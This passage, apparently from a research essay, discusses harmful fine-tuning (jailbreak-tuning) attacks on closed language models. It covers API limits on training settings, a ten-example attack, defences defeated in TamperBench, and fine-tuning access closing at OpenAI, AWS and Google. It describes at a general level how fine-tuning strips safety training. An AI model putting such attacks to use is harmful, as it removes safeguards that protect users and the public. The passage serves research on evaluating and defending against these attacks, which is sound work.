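Limits on training settings offer only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide shows that customers can adjust the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, but not the optimizer or the loss. They must also provide at least ten examples, but Qi and colleagues needed only ten for their attack. These limits do rule out the elaborate search over attacks that defeated TAR and the other defences in TamperBench.

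Murphy and colleagues argue that, because of these safeguards, earlier studies of open-weight and older closed models "tell us little about the vulnerability of current closed-weight commercial models". This is right about the service as a whole, since those studies estimate only one of the four factors. But Murphy and colleagues also found that $h$ can be very high in commercial models, and that the safeguards on the services they attacked in 2025 didn't reliably compensate for it.

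### Which frontier models can outsiders still test?

Outside researchers can run fine-tuning attacks on a closed model only if its provider lets customers fine-tune it, and OpenAI is ending that access. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning. On July 2, it restricted new jobs to organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop new jobs for them too. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the jailbreak-tuning experiments on either model.

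The models OpenAI offered for fine-tuning were already well behind the frontier. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI now recommends a GPT-6 model to replace GPT-4.1.

The position at other companies is less clear. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku and several of Amazon's Nova models as tunable. Google has let customers tune Gemini 2.5 models, but in the first half of 2026 customers wrote that they couldn't tune Gemini 3 models, in posts such as *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. In June, the news site StreamingMeme reported in *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) that Google's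 documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable, so access may have widened since.

Closing a fine-tuning service is a very effective safeguard because it stops customers from attacking the model through training. But if the model's weights are also private, outsiders can no longer test any of the three claims on it, and whether those claims hold would still matter if someone stole the weights.

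Access to a fine-tuning service wouldn't be enough to test the third claim. Customers can add safety examples to their own data, as Qi and colleagues did, but they can't change the loss, inspect the weights, or repeat the safety training with Booster in place of plain SFT. A developer could do all of this privately, and Wallace and colleagues have shown that OpenAI can run the attack half of the experiment. For everyone else, the closest substitute is to apply the defence in an extra round of training on a large open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b, and then attack the resulting model.
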